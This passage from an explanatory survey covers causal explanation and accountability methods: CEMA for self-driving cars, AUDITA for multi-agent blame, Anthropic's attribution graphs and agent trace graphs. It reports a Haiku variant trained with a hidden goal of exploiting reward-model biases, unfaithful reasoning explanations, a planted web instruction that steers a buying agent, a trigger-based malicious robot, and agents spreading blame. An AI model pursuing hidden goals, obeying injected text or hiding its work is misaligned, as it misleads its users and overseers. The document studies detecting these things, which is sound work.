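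In one test scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the self-driving car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. When a passenger asks why, CEMA rewinds the scene a few seconds, to before the lane change, and simulates 100 possible futures from there. The other vehicle's goals and paths vary across these futures, and the car's own planner, IGP2, plans the car's actions in each.

CEMA uses these futures to give two types of explanation. To find the purpose of the lane change, it compares futures with and without the lane change on average time to the destination, collisions and other quantities that the planner takes into account. Travel time differs most here, so the explanation is that changing lanes will "decrease the time to the goal". To find what in the traffic led to the lane change, CEMA fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that predicts from yes-or-no features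 whether the lane change happens. The features with the largest weights become the explanation, in this case that the other vehicle is slower and decelerating.

CEMA does not need a surrogate for the policy because IGP2 itself makes the decisions in the simulated futures. The regression weights are still correlations, however. Choosing the other drivers' goals at random works partly like an experiment, but a driver who intends to turn right will both brake and turn. Braking and turning then appear together in most futures, and the regression may not show which one the planner responded to.

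Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four scenarios, and the causes it found matched explanations that IGP2's designers had written. In a version of the lane-change scenario with 20 vehicles and 180 features, most of them irrelevant, CEMA found the same main causes. The results changed little when they reduced the number of simulated futures or made the predictions of other drivers' behaviour less certain.

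They then tested the explanations on people. In a first survey, 54 people watched animations of the scenarios and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. In a second, 200 people each rated ten explanations on a five-point scale, drawn at random from a pool of five by CEMA and the 25 best-rated human ones for each scenario. The average rating was 3.31. Human explanations scored 0.16 points lower than CEMA's, but the difference was not significant. When CEMA's explanations were not in bold type, the gap was 0.22 points and significant.

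Half of the 200 people answered questions about their trust in self-driving cars before reading the explanations, and the other half answered afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the group that answered afterwards, a small but significant difference. That group had read human explanations as well as CEMA's, so the difference can't be attributed to CEMA's explanations alone. People who rated CEMA's explanations highly also trusted the cars more, but this may be because people who already trust self-driving cars like the explanations better.

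Trust stayed low overall, and several participants said they wanted the car to drive more cautiously. Telling them that a risky-looking manoeuvre saves time would not reassure them. The study did not test whether participants could predict the car's next move, so it is unclear whether the explanations improved their mental models of the car.

A sensible explanation can also hide a harmful goal. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) describes a car that drives into a crash after detecting another car's turn signal. A reasonable car might do this because it predicts that the other car will turn, while a "pathological" one might have the crash as its goal, perhaps for insurance fraud. Both could produce the same explanation, that going ahead would probably not cause a crash. To tell them apart, the investigator has to ask what the car would have done in other circumstances, for example if the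 other car had not been signalling.

### Responsibility among robots and software agents

When several machines and programs act together, each company involved has a reason to blame another and perhaps to alter the records. Du and Chen designed AUDITA for this situation. It covers robots, language-model agents and human supervisors, who all send commands through a shared channel.

Each message carries its author's digital signature, a list of the earlier messages it acts on, and the effect the author intends it to have. A recorder seals the messages in batches, using a cryptographic code that no longer matches if anybody changes or deletes one. After an accident, AUDITA follows the listed messages back from the harmful action. It then assigns responsibility in three steps:

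1. It drops any command whose intended effect never happened or never contributed to the accident.
2. It applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to the remaining commands. If a cause consists of x commands and the test holds w other variables fixed, each command in it scores 1/(x + w). Two commands that were each enough to cause the accident score 1/2 each, like the robot's two faults.
3. It reruns the event without the supposed cause and reports the cause only if this makes the accident sufficiently less likely.

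A command that someone should have sent but didn't can also be a cause. If a supervisor had a duty to stop the machines before a worker entered, the missing stop command gets its own node in the causal map.

AUDITA's verdict distinguishes causing an accident from being at fault for it. AUDITA finds a party culpable only if the party has some responsibility for the accident and broke a duty registered for it, either through its own signed conduct or by failing to act. Du and Chen prove that a party that kept to its duties cannot be found culpable, even if the others conspire against it.

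One of their attacks shows why this separation is needed. A malicious robot drives into a worker if the planner's routine message arrives, and otherwise behaves normally. The planner's harmless message is then a cause of the injury, because the worker would have been safe without it. Every signature is valid, and every rerun confirms the result. In 600 simulated incidents with attacks of this kind, the innocent party's causal score rose to 1 every time, but AUDITA never found that party culpable and also identified the attacker.

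Du and Chen acknowledge that the guarantee follows from how they constructed the verdict. It is only as good as the registered duties, and it involves a tradeoff because an agent can follow every rule and still cause harm through an honest mistake. They prove that when such mistakes are possible, no standard based on the records alone can both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every agent whose wrong answer caused harm.

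Most tests of AUDITA used a simulated factory with accident types based on 42 public records of robot accidents. Error was the total difference between the reported and correct responsibility scores. AUDITA's error was zero on all five main accident types, while language models asked to name the culprit averaged between 0.30 and 0.34. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, AUDITA assigned no blame, but the language models named a culprit every time, although their instructions allowed them to answer "NONE".

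The correct scores in these tests come from the same definitions of responsibility and duty that AUDITA uses. The perfect results therefore show that the program applies those definitions correctly, but they are little evidence of whether a court or an accident investigator would agree with the definitions.

A second set of tests used real mistakes by language-model agents working together on school-level maths problems, and some faults the researchers planted. AUDITA's error was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language-model judge and 0.223 for Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. Without the duties, AUDITA's error rose to 0.408. AUDITA had no advantage on 184 existing logs that nobody could rerun, where a reduced version that only reads the log named the right agent 41% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for the judges.

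AUDITA's guarantees rest on three assumptions about the records and the system behind them:

- **Engineers can rerun the system exactly.** This requires fixed model weights and controlled randomness. With a commercial model that may answer differently each time, the rerun gives only a statistical estimate.
- **All influence between the parties passes through the recorded channel.** When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination elsewhere, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible, though AUDITA did not shift it onto anyone else.
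- **Nobody has stolen a signing key.** A stolen key would let a thief act in someone else's name.

If these assumptions hold, the signatures protect AUDITA's verdicts from forged entries. Forged entries had no effect on the verdicts when the records were signed, but on an unsigned copy of the same records they led AUDITA to blame an innocent party in all 450 tests. Deleted entries do affect the verdict, so AUDITA reports a range of possible scores and identifies which party's entries are missing.

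AUDITA also relies on authors to list the messages they acted on. The recorder rejects a command that lists none, but a dishonest author could presumably list a harmless message and leave out the one that led to the command.

### The choice of variables and of what is normal

A degree of responsibility depends on how the mapmaker divides the situation into variables. Suppose two pallets were in the robot's aisle, and either one alone would have blocked it. If the map has one node for "aisle blocked", the low battery scores 1/2. If each pallet has its own node, two changes are needed before the turn depends on the battery, so the battery's score falls to 1/3 even though nothing in the warehouse has changed. AUDITA prevents one version of this problem, since a party cannot lower its score by splitting a command into several messages, but somebody still has to choose the other variables.

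Whether a person counts as a cause can depend on a single arrow in the causal map. Kacianka (2022), in *Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems*, models the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving test car with a safety driver on board. The map allows three readings: the safety driver may be able to change the car's path directly, may only be able to influence it through the software, or may have no influence. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) models the same crash such that a different action by the driver would not have prevented it, so in that model the driver is not a cause and cannot be held accountable. An investigator would have to check the model against the car's design and the timing of the crash.

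Every counterfactual also needs an alternative, and somebody has to decide which alternatives are normal. The King's College group compares an obstacle with an empty piece of road. For a parked van, an investigator might instead ask what would have happened if it had stood half a metre further from the lane. In AUDITA, the registered duties determine what counts as normal. A supervisor who sent no stop command is a cause if the rules required one, and otherwise does not appear in the map. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases.

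CEMA takes its alternatives from predictions of what other drivers will do, then makes unlikely ones more common so that they appear in the simulations. A path with predicted probability θ gets the new probability

(θ + α)/(1 + dα)

where d is the number of possible paths and α is a constant, set to 0.1 in the main tests. If IGP2 gives three paths probabilities of 98%, 2% and 0%, CEMA simulates them with probabilities of about 83%, 9% and 8%. A path that the planner considered impossible now occurs in one future out of thirteen. This helps CEMA to find causes that would otherwise never vary, but the explanation then describes traffic that the planner did not expect.

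### Errors in the simulator and the time a search takes

All these methods replay events in software. For a simulated crash, the answer is exact because the crash happened in the simulator. To study a real crash, an investigator would first have to reconstruct it. If the simulated car brakes slightly better than the real one, removing an obstacle might appear to prevent a crash that would have happened anyway. Neither the King's College group nor Du and Chen tested their methods on a physical vehicle or robot.

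Gyevnar and colleagues' test of less certain predictions covers only part of this problem. The test changes how often each predicted path occurs, but IGP2 predicts at most three paths per vehicle. If a driver might have swerved in a way IGP2 did not predict, no simulated future includes the swerve, so CEMA cannot be used to test whether it would have mattered.

The time these methods take limits their use in real time. Yaacov and colleagues' search for a changed scene in which the crash doesn't happen took 7 to 15 minutes in MetaDrive, with 400 simulations per crash. AUDITA took 0.92 seconds for an incident with 8 interacting commands, 15 seconds for 12 and 62 seconds for 14, so an operator in a busy factory could soon have to wait too long. CEMA simulates 100 futures, fewer than most of the crash searches needed, and its designers mean it for conversations in which a passenger asks about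 a manoeuvre that is planned, under way or already over. A safety driver who has a second or two to decide whether to brake could not use a method that starts by rewinding the scene.

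## Tracing causes inside a language model

The searches for the causes of a crash changed the car's surroundings but did not look inside its neural network. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published a method for mapping causes inside a network. They call the maps attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method and tries it on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time.

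A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It passes the text so far through a stack of layers, most of which have two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position with a large set of artificial neurons. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. The decision here is the choice of a token, and an attribution graph is a local map of one such choice.

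### From neurons to a graph

Single neurons make poor nodes because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs using units called features. Each feature reads the information at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. Training penalises the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output at each layer. It also penalises the total activity of the features, which keeps most of them switched off at any moment. Haiku's largest transcoder has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

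People then read passages in which a feature is active and give the feature a label, such as "Texas". In CW-Net, by contrast, the designers chose the concepts first and trained the network to predict them.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, a surrogate that has to imitate every layer as well as the final answer. For the small research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The team tested only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Haiku's replacement has a higher normalised reconstruction error, 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the small model's.

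To explain one answer, the researchers take these steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record where its attention goes.
2. Work out which features are active, and add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output.
3. Calculate the direct effect of each active node on each later one, holding attention at the recorded pattern.
4. Prune the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the answer.
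5. Group related features by hand into "supernodes".
6. Suppress or swap features in the original model to test the graph.

After the second step, the surrogate gives exactly the same output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses these graphs to study planning, notes that the match holds only for the given input, because the error nodes are specific to it. The match is also no evidence that the features are right, because a surrogate built from a transcoder that had learned nothing would match too, with the error nodes making up the whole difference.

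An arrow's value is the activity of the earlier feature multiplied by a weight:

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

Suppose a "say Austin" feature, which makes "Austin" more likely as the next word, has arrows from three nodes. A "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5, so its arrow adds 2.0. A "say a capital" feature adds 1.2 and an error node adds 0.3. The total is 3.5, so "say Austin" is active if its threshold is 1. With the Texas feature at zero, the total would be 1.5 and "say Austin" would still be active. The arrows add up exactly only because the method freezes attention and the model's internal scaling factors.

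Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. To prune it, the program ignores the signs of the arrows' weights and scales the weights entering each node so that they sum to 1. In the example, Texas supplies 2.0/3.5, or 57%, of the input to "say Austin". If "say Austin" supplies 60% of the input to the answer, Texas has an influence of 0.57 × 0.60 = 0.34 along this path. The program adds up the influence along all such paths. Because it ignores signs, a feature that works against the answer can rank as high as one that supports it.

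With the usual settings, pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of arrows about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues report the graph's completeness at several settings for one prompt that asks for an acronym. Completeness is the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from the remaining graph rather than from error nodes or pruned nodes.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
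|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph with fifty-five nodes is still hard to read, so the researchers simplify it further for the published diagrams. They merge features that play the same role in a prompt, such as three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. They tried to automate this but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. They also leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those indicating that a prompt is about arithmetic. They chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these final diagrams explain, so the completeness scores apply to a larger graph than the one most readers see.

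### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It might have memorised that answer from a similar sentence, or it might first identify the state and then its capital. Lindsey and colleagues' graph includes both routes. The longer one has two branches that meet:

Dallas → Texas → say Austin

capital → say a capital → say Austin

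There are also direct arrows from the Dallas features to the answer, which act as a shortcut.

The researchers labelled and grouped the features before intervening on them in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

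The researchers then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find features for another state. This gave a matching graph with California in the middle and Sacramento at the end. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The fall in the Texas features is weak evidence for the graph because it was almost bound to happen. Ameisen and colleagues explain that when attention is frozen, a change to one feature reaches the next along the same fixed paths that define the arrow, so the experiment nearly has to confirm a direct effect. The change could have failed to carry on through later steps to the answer, so this tests the graph better. "Sacramento" is strong evidence because it is a specific prediction, and random damage to the model would be unlikely to produce it. The prompt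 still contained "Dallas", so at these strengths the California features also outweighed the shortcut to "Austin".

However, the researchers often have to set a feature to a negative multiple of its original value, because setting it to zero may not change the answer. In the numerical example above, setting the Texas feature to zero did not switch "say Austin" off, but setting it to −4 would, by bringing the total down to −0.5. Some of the swaps to places that were not US states also needed a stronger intervention. A strong intervention shows that a feature can steer the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much the feature contributed in the ordinary run.

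Even so, swapping features is the kind of test that was missing for the car that stopped beside a cone.

### Checking what a model writes about its reasoning

Auditors can also use a graph to check a model's explanation of how it reached an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Haiku correctly answers 36 + 59 but, when asked how, describes the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1. The graph shows a different method, in which one path estimates the size of the sum, another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95.

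Ameisen and colleagues checked this by suppressing features. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which keeps the tens digit and ends in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The general finding is better supported, because changing the last-digit features left the path for rough size mostly intact.

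In another case, the researchers asked Haiku for the cosine of a large number. According to its output, it had run a calculation, but they found no sign of one in its features. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic case, since the graph captures only part of the computation and may have missed the calculation.

Two later projects try to use graphs to check written reasoning without a person reading every node. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each step and looks for structural patterns that predict a mistake. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies circuit tracing to selected tokens and combines the results into a compact graph for each sentence. A pattern that predicts mistakes could help an operator decide which steps to check, but it would not explain what went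 wrong.

### How often the arrows are right

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the arrows across 20 prompts by switching off each feature in the graph and measuring the change in later features. The Spearman correlation between the graph's predictions and the measured effects was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely. But the test held attention fixed and blocked knock-on effects in the layers where the researchers made the change, so part of the agreement comes from the near-automatic direct effects.

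They then made the same change in the original model and in the surrogate with its error nodes, and compared how the internal states shifted. One layer later, the two models' shifts pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The difference grew considerably over the following layers. A single arrow between nearby layers is therefore more reliable than a long chain of arrows, which needs to be tested separately.

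Larger transcoders reproduced the model's activity more accurately but showed signs of being slightly less faithful on this test. A surrogate can fit better without getting closer to the real causes, as with the rule about the warehouse robot's lamp, and more than one explanation can fit the same network.

The cross-layer design can hide causes. When each layer has its own simpler transcoder, the graph for a prompt asking which country goes with Copenhagen shows Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer version merges these repeated steps. In the team's comparison, this shortened the average path from prompt to answer from 3.7 steps to 2.3, which makes the graph much easier to read. But if the original model does contain the repeated exchange, the shorter graph misrepresents how the model works.

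Outside Anthropic, the AI company Goodfire tried the method on a simple mechanism that researchers already understood. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* concludes that transcoders can find interesting structure with limited human guidance. It also reports hints that transcoders may divide the computation differently from other methods or from the model itself.

*DifFRACT* (2026) adapted the method to image generators and tested the graphs by switching off single nodes in the original models. Median Spearman correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.69 across three models. The paper also checked whether the arrows into a node add up to its activity. The median error was 20% in one model and 43% in another, though many nodes in the second were so weakly active that even a small error was a large percentage. The correlations are close enough to the 0.72 for Anthropic's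 small model to suggest that the method carries over to other networks, but they are too low for an operator to act on a single untested arrow.

### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

Frozen attention is one of the main reasons these graphs fail. A graph shows what information attention moves from one position to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. In the graph, the answer "B" comes from a feature that responds to text following "(b)". The graph omits the key step of how the model picked out 1945 as the correct year. An agent choosing from a list of tools in its prompt faces a similar task, so a graph of that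 choice could easily leave out the reason an operator wants to see.

One remedy would be to trace attention to pairs of features, one at the position receiving information and one at the position supplying it. The number of pairs grows quickly. Two positions with 235 active features each already have 235² = 55,225 pairs. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training transcoders and building graphs, cites a follow-up on this problem, *Tracing attention computation through feature interactions*.

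Error nodes are a different problem because they have no label and no arrows leading into them. When a user asked for malware in a sentence with scrambled letters and capitals, Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell what triggered the refusal. Transcoders are likely to do worst on unusual text, and people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual text on purpose.

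The graphs also show only active features, although a decision can depend on a feature that stayed off. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. If the model wrongly treats a name as familiar and makes something up, part of the explanation is that the "can't answer" features were off, but the graph has no nodes for them. The missing stop command in AUDITA was also an absence, and it could be a cause only because someone added a node for it.

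The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin". They then activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, and the model claimed Batkin plays chess. To find such a mechanism, someone has to guess which second prompt to compare with the first.

Finally, each graph explains one token, but an agent may write thousands of tokens before it acts. *GraphGhost* (2025) joins the graphs of many tokens into one by keeping every node and arrow that appears in any of them. The combined graph records only that a dependency exists, so a factor that was decisive once looks the same as one that had a slight effect throughout.

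### The labour of reading a graph

Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained reader can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, though testing takes additional time. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic estimates that the work takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers can mislabel features. The team at first thought that one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it represented only the addition of a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They could correct the label because they could check every two-digit addition, whereas nobody can check every possible input for a feature labelled "harmful request". Features may be narrower than their labels. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature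 was active on all of them.

Several groups are trying to automate the interpretation of attribution graphs. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used the language model GPT-5 mini to label features, and tested the process on 15 reference graphs and a task about state capitals. Its grouping step ignores where in the text a feature is active and how the features connect, both of which human readers use. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a clustering technique to reduce the labour of grouping. Human experts still worked out the final diagram in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the graphs to models that also process images.

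An automatic label would have to be more reliable than a plausible guess, because a reader will learn a false reason from a wrong label even if the arrows are accurate.

### Agents and audits before release

In May 2025, Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, a library for drawing these graphs on open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Users can also set features to chosen values and see how the output changes. Researchers have since begun to study agents' decisions this way.

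*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) examines the moment when a model starts to call an outside tool, a decision that draws on the wording of the request, the task and the tool definitions. The study first maps how the model's components, including attention, contribute to the decision. It then changes the internal state where these contributions combine to test how that state affects the decision. Transcoder features are used to divide the state into positive and negative contributions. This design suits agents better than an attribution graph alone because it includes attention and tests a decision with consequences outside the text.

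*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) builds feature graphs for models that store and retrieve information. For each prompt, it keeps the 4,096 most influential features, then prunes to the smallest graph that retains 80% of the nodes' influence and 95% of the arrows' influence.

In a study relevant to audits, Lindsey and colleagues examined a version of Haiku with a hidden goal. It had been trained to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One bias was to give recipes higher scores if they included chocolate, even when it was unsuitable. When a user asked for the best ingredient for a soup, Haiku answered "Chocolate".

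The graph contained features for reward-model biases, but their path to "chocolate" was weak. Ordinary recipe features, such as those for herbs, had a stronger effect. Yet suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". An auditor who followed only the strongest arrows would have attributed the answer to the recipe features and missed the hidden goal. The bias features were also active in every conversation formatted as a dialogue between a person and an assistant, which might be a better warning sign than any single arrow.

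The researchers already knew which biases the training had planted, so this case does not show how often an auditor would find an unknown goal. Lindsey and colleagues themselves think it very likely that the method would miss important computation, and say that finding nothing should change an auditor's opinion only modestly. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the method would find such a goal a quarter of the time with no false alarms. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance is still

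(0.20 × 0.75)/(0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80) = 0.158,

or about 16%.

Developers also use other internal tools in audits. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model. Anthropic analysed episodes of misaligned behaviour using vectors that represent emotions, programs that describe internal activity in words, and features from sparse autoencoders. Ameisen and colleagues explain that sparse autoencoders break down the model's internal state, whereas transcoders break down the computation that links one state to the next. Autoencoder features can provide nodes for a causal map, but someone still has to establish the arrows between them. Peiris points out that the card does not present results from its two main sets of tools together for the episodes that matter most for alignment, so readers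 cannot check one set against the other in those cases.

### Running the method while a model acts

A live version would need a transcoder trained before the model starts work. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this training takes about 210 hours on an H100 AI processor for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for a model with 9 billion. The operator would probably need to train a new transcoder, or at least retest the old one, after each substantial update to the model.

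Each graph takes longer to build when more features are active. Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so a 100-token prompt has about 23,500 and an agent's working text of 10,000 tokens has about 2.35 million. Programs can save time by following only the most influential features, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses at most 7,500. *DifFRACT*'s graphs took an average of 23 minutes for one image generator and 46 for another on a single A100, an older processor. Those times do not transfer directly to language models, but they suggest that large graphs are far from instant.

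Reading the graphs is the larger obstacle. At one to two hours per graph, reading one for every token of a 300-token message would take 300 to 600 hours. A live system would have to choose a few decisive tokens, such as those that start a tool call or specify the file to delete, and interpret their graphs automatically.

A simpler option is to show a few features that engineers have already tested. Calculating a feature's activity only requires multiplying two lists of numbers and comparing the result with a threshold, so the display could keep up with the model. It would resemble CW-Net's dashboard and share its main weakness, that a displayed number can reflect something other than the concept it is labeled with. An effect that engineers confirmed on test prompts may also not occur on a new prompt.

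If the system saved the exact text and model version, investigators could build the full graph later. This is easier than reconstructing a crash, which requires simulating other drivers.

Some agents, such as one about to delete a company's records, could also wait 20 minutes for a program to draw a graph, though a car in the middle of a manoeuvre could not. The delay would be worthwhile only if the automatic reading of the graph found real faults. Researchers could measure this by planting hidden goals in some models, mixing them with ordinary ones, and counting how many of the hidden goals the program finds and how often it raises a false alarm.

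## Recording what language-model agents do as a graph

An attribution graph explains the choice of one token, but an agent may make hundreds of model calls, run programs, read files and pass work to other agents before it does anything of consequence. To follow all this, engineers can turn the agent's trace into a graph whose nodes are whole events and objects. In this graph, the language model appears only as something that takes in and outputs text.

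Suppose a warehouse manager asks a planning agent to replace the robot's worn battery. The planner reads the maintenance file, searches the web for suppliers and sends a message to a buying agent. The buyer checks the purchasing policy in its memory and places an order. Software between the agents and their tools can log each step, and the log converts directly into arrows. All the arrows in the table below point in the direction of influence, so a "read" arrow goes from the file to the model call that read it.

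| From | Arrow | To |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | delegated | Planning agent |
| Maintenance file | read | Planner's model call |
| Supplier's web page | read | Planner's model call |
| Planner's model call | wrote | Message to buyer |
| Message to buyer | read | Buyer's model call |
| Purchasing policy in memory | read | Buyer's model call |
| Buyer's model call | invoked | Ordering tool |

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graph of this type as evidence for investigating harm caused by agents. Its nodes are the people or organisations responsible, the agents, model calls, passages of context, tool calls, memory cells, messages and files. It has the four arrow types in the table and two more, "contextualized" and "emitted", presumably for text entering and leaving a model call, respectively.

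### Recorded and inferred arrows

All seven arrows in the table are recorded, meaning that a program observed somebody opening the file or sending the message. None of them shows why the buyer ordered one battery rather than another. The planner had both the maintenance file and the supplier's page in its context. It may have followed either the file or a sentence on the page telling AI agents to recommend the most expensive battery. The recorded graph would be the same in both cases, because "read" means only that the text was available.

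Someone has to infer the influence before drawing an arrow from that sentence to the order. The most reliable way is to delete the sentence and rerun the planner. If the planner recommends the expensive battery in 19 of 20 reruns with the sentence and in 4 of 20 without it, that is good evidence of an influence. If the page had two such sentences, deleting either one alone might change nothing, as with the robot that had two faults at once.

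The computation these tests require grows quickly. Sardianos and colleagues point out that any token in a shared context could have influenced any later action. If 100 model calls share a context and each adds one passage for the later calls to read, there are 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 possible influences. Testing each one 20 times would take 99,000 reruns.

HANSARD reduces the number of possible influences by treating all the text that arrives from one source at one time as a single passage. It then checks whether each passage resembles the output in wording or meaning. If the investigator has access to the model's internals, attention or attribution scores can narrow the list further. Sardianos and colleagues use these steps only to choose which influences to test first, and accept only the reruns as evidence of a cause. This division is sensible, but the screening can discard a real cause. For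 example, a note that "the budget is frozen" might stop an agent from ordering anything, leaving no order to compare with the note.

### A live graph of scientific work

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Graph of Trace*, built a display that grows while an agent carries out scientific computing tasks. It works as follows:

1. After each subtask, the agent reports what it did and which earlier results it relied on.
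2. A second language model, the monitor, turns the report into one or more nodes and chooses their parents from the existing nodes.
3. A parser rejects any node that has the wrong format, names a parent that does not exist or would create a cycle.
4. The program adds the remaining nodes to a file that allows no later changes, and the display updates.

The user sees the conversation and the agent's actions on the left, the graph in the middle and the details of a selected node on the right.

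Under the monitor's instructions, an arrow should represent a logical reason for the later step, not just the order of events. The arrows are therefore inferred from the agent's own report rather than from a rerun. The parser can confirm that a parent exists, but not that the later step depended on it. For steps that run code, a record of whether the later program opened a file that the earlier one wrote would provide an independent check.

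The agent is also instructed not to report planning, debugging or exploratory work. An agent that tried six analyses might therefore include only the one with the best result in the graph, although a scientific reviewer would particularly want to know about the other five. The user could find them only by reading the conversation panel.

Five experts in AI, neuroscience and biology tested the display on seven workflows, most of which reproduced analyses from published research. Three workflows used data from a brain–computer interface competition. The others covered recognition memory, reward signals in the hippocampus, emotion recognition from brain waves, and a comparison of three standard machine-learning methods. In the emotion workflow, the graph split into four branches, one for each frequency band, which rejoined at a node that compared the results.

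The experts counted the correct nodes and arrows in each graph and rated the display on five-point scales. They also rated how usable the agent's dialogue, logs and code were without the graph.

| Workflow | Correct nodes | Correct arrows | Interpretability | Usability | Usability without graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23/23 | 30/32 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 9/9 | 8/8 | 5 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 21/21 | 26/26 | 5 | 4 | 1.6 |
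| 4 | 18/18 | 19/21 | 4 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 5 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 12/13 | 15/15 | 5 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 13/13 | 18/18 | 5 | 5 | 3.0 |
| All | 101/103 | 120/125 | 4.43 | 4.29 | 2.51 |

98% of the nodes and 96% of the arrows were correct. If the 125 arrows were independent, their true error rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%. But the arrows come from only seven graphs, and an early mistake by the monitor can lead to others. Four of the seven graphs contained at least one wrong node or arrow, which matters more to anyone relying on a whole graph.

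The score also appears to count only the arrows the monitor drew, so missing arrows would not lower it. Gao and colleagues report that the monitor sometimes failed to connect preparatory steps to the experiments that needed them, or experiments to the final report. In other cases, after a long run, the monitor attached a new branch to the last node of the previous branch, which made independent experiments look like a sequence.

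The team calculated the average delay of 1.6 seconds from the midpoints of ranges the experts ticked, such as "under 2 seconds" or "2–5 seconds", rather than timing it directly. The agent also sometimes finished several subtasks before reporting any of them, so the graph could fall further behind the work.

The difference in usability, 4.29 against 2.51, is large, but the ratings come from only five people, who knew which display was new. One of the ratings without the graph is 0.8, although the scale runs from 1 to 5. The largest graph, with 23 nodes, received only 2 for both interpretability and usability. One with 21 nodes scored much higher, so size may not be the reason. Gao and colleagues do acknowledge that the display cannot collapse groups of nodes when there are hundreds.

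A test this small is enough to show that a language model can turn an agent's reports into a graph that experts mostly accept, quickly enough for them to follow the work. Gao and colleagues go further and conclude that the display enabled "real-time auditing". However, none of the workflows contained a planted error for the experts to find, and users cannot yet return to an earlier step to correct the agent, a feature the team plans to add.

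### Records the agents cannot write

Graph of Trace depends on an agent that reports its work honestly and on time. Sardianos and colleagues instead assume that the suspects in an investigation may have produced the record. They describe HANSARD as "an architecture, not a system" and report no test results, error rates or running costs for it.

In their design, separate programs called witnesses record events at five points that an agent must pass to act: model calls, tool calls, messages to other agents, memory writes and delegation. Each witness seals its entries with cryptographic codes, much as AUDITA does, and numbers them so that a missing entry leaves a gap. If entry 44 arrives right after entry 42, the system can raise an alarm immediately.

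The witnesses also label each passage of context with its source. The supplier's page stays labeled as untrusted web content even if the planner describes it as company policy. If the planner copies the page into shared memory and no record shows that anyone checked it, the system flags the copy before other agents rely on it.

Another alarm concerns what Sardianos and colleagues call attribution laundering, which means spreading a harmful act across interchangeable agents so that none of them seems necessary for it. They measure this after an incident with reruns. Let v(S) be the amount by which removing a set of agents S reduces the probability of the harm, and let A be the set of all the agents. Then

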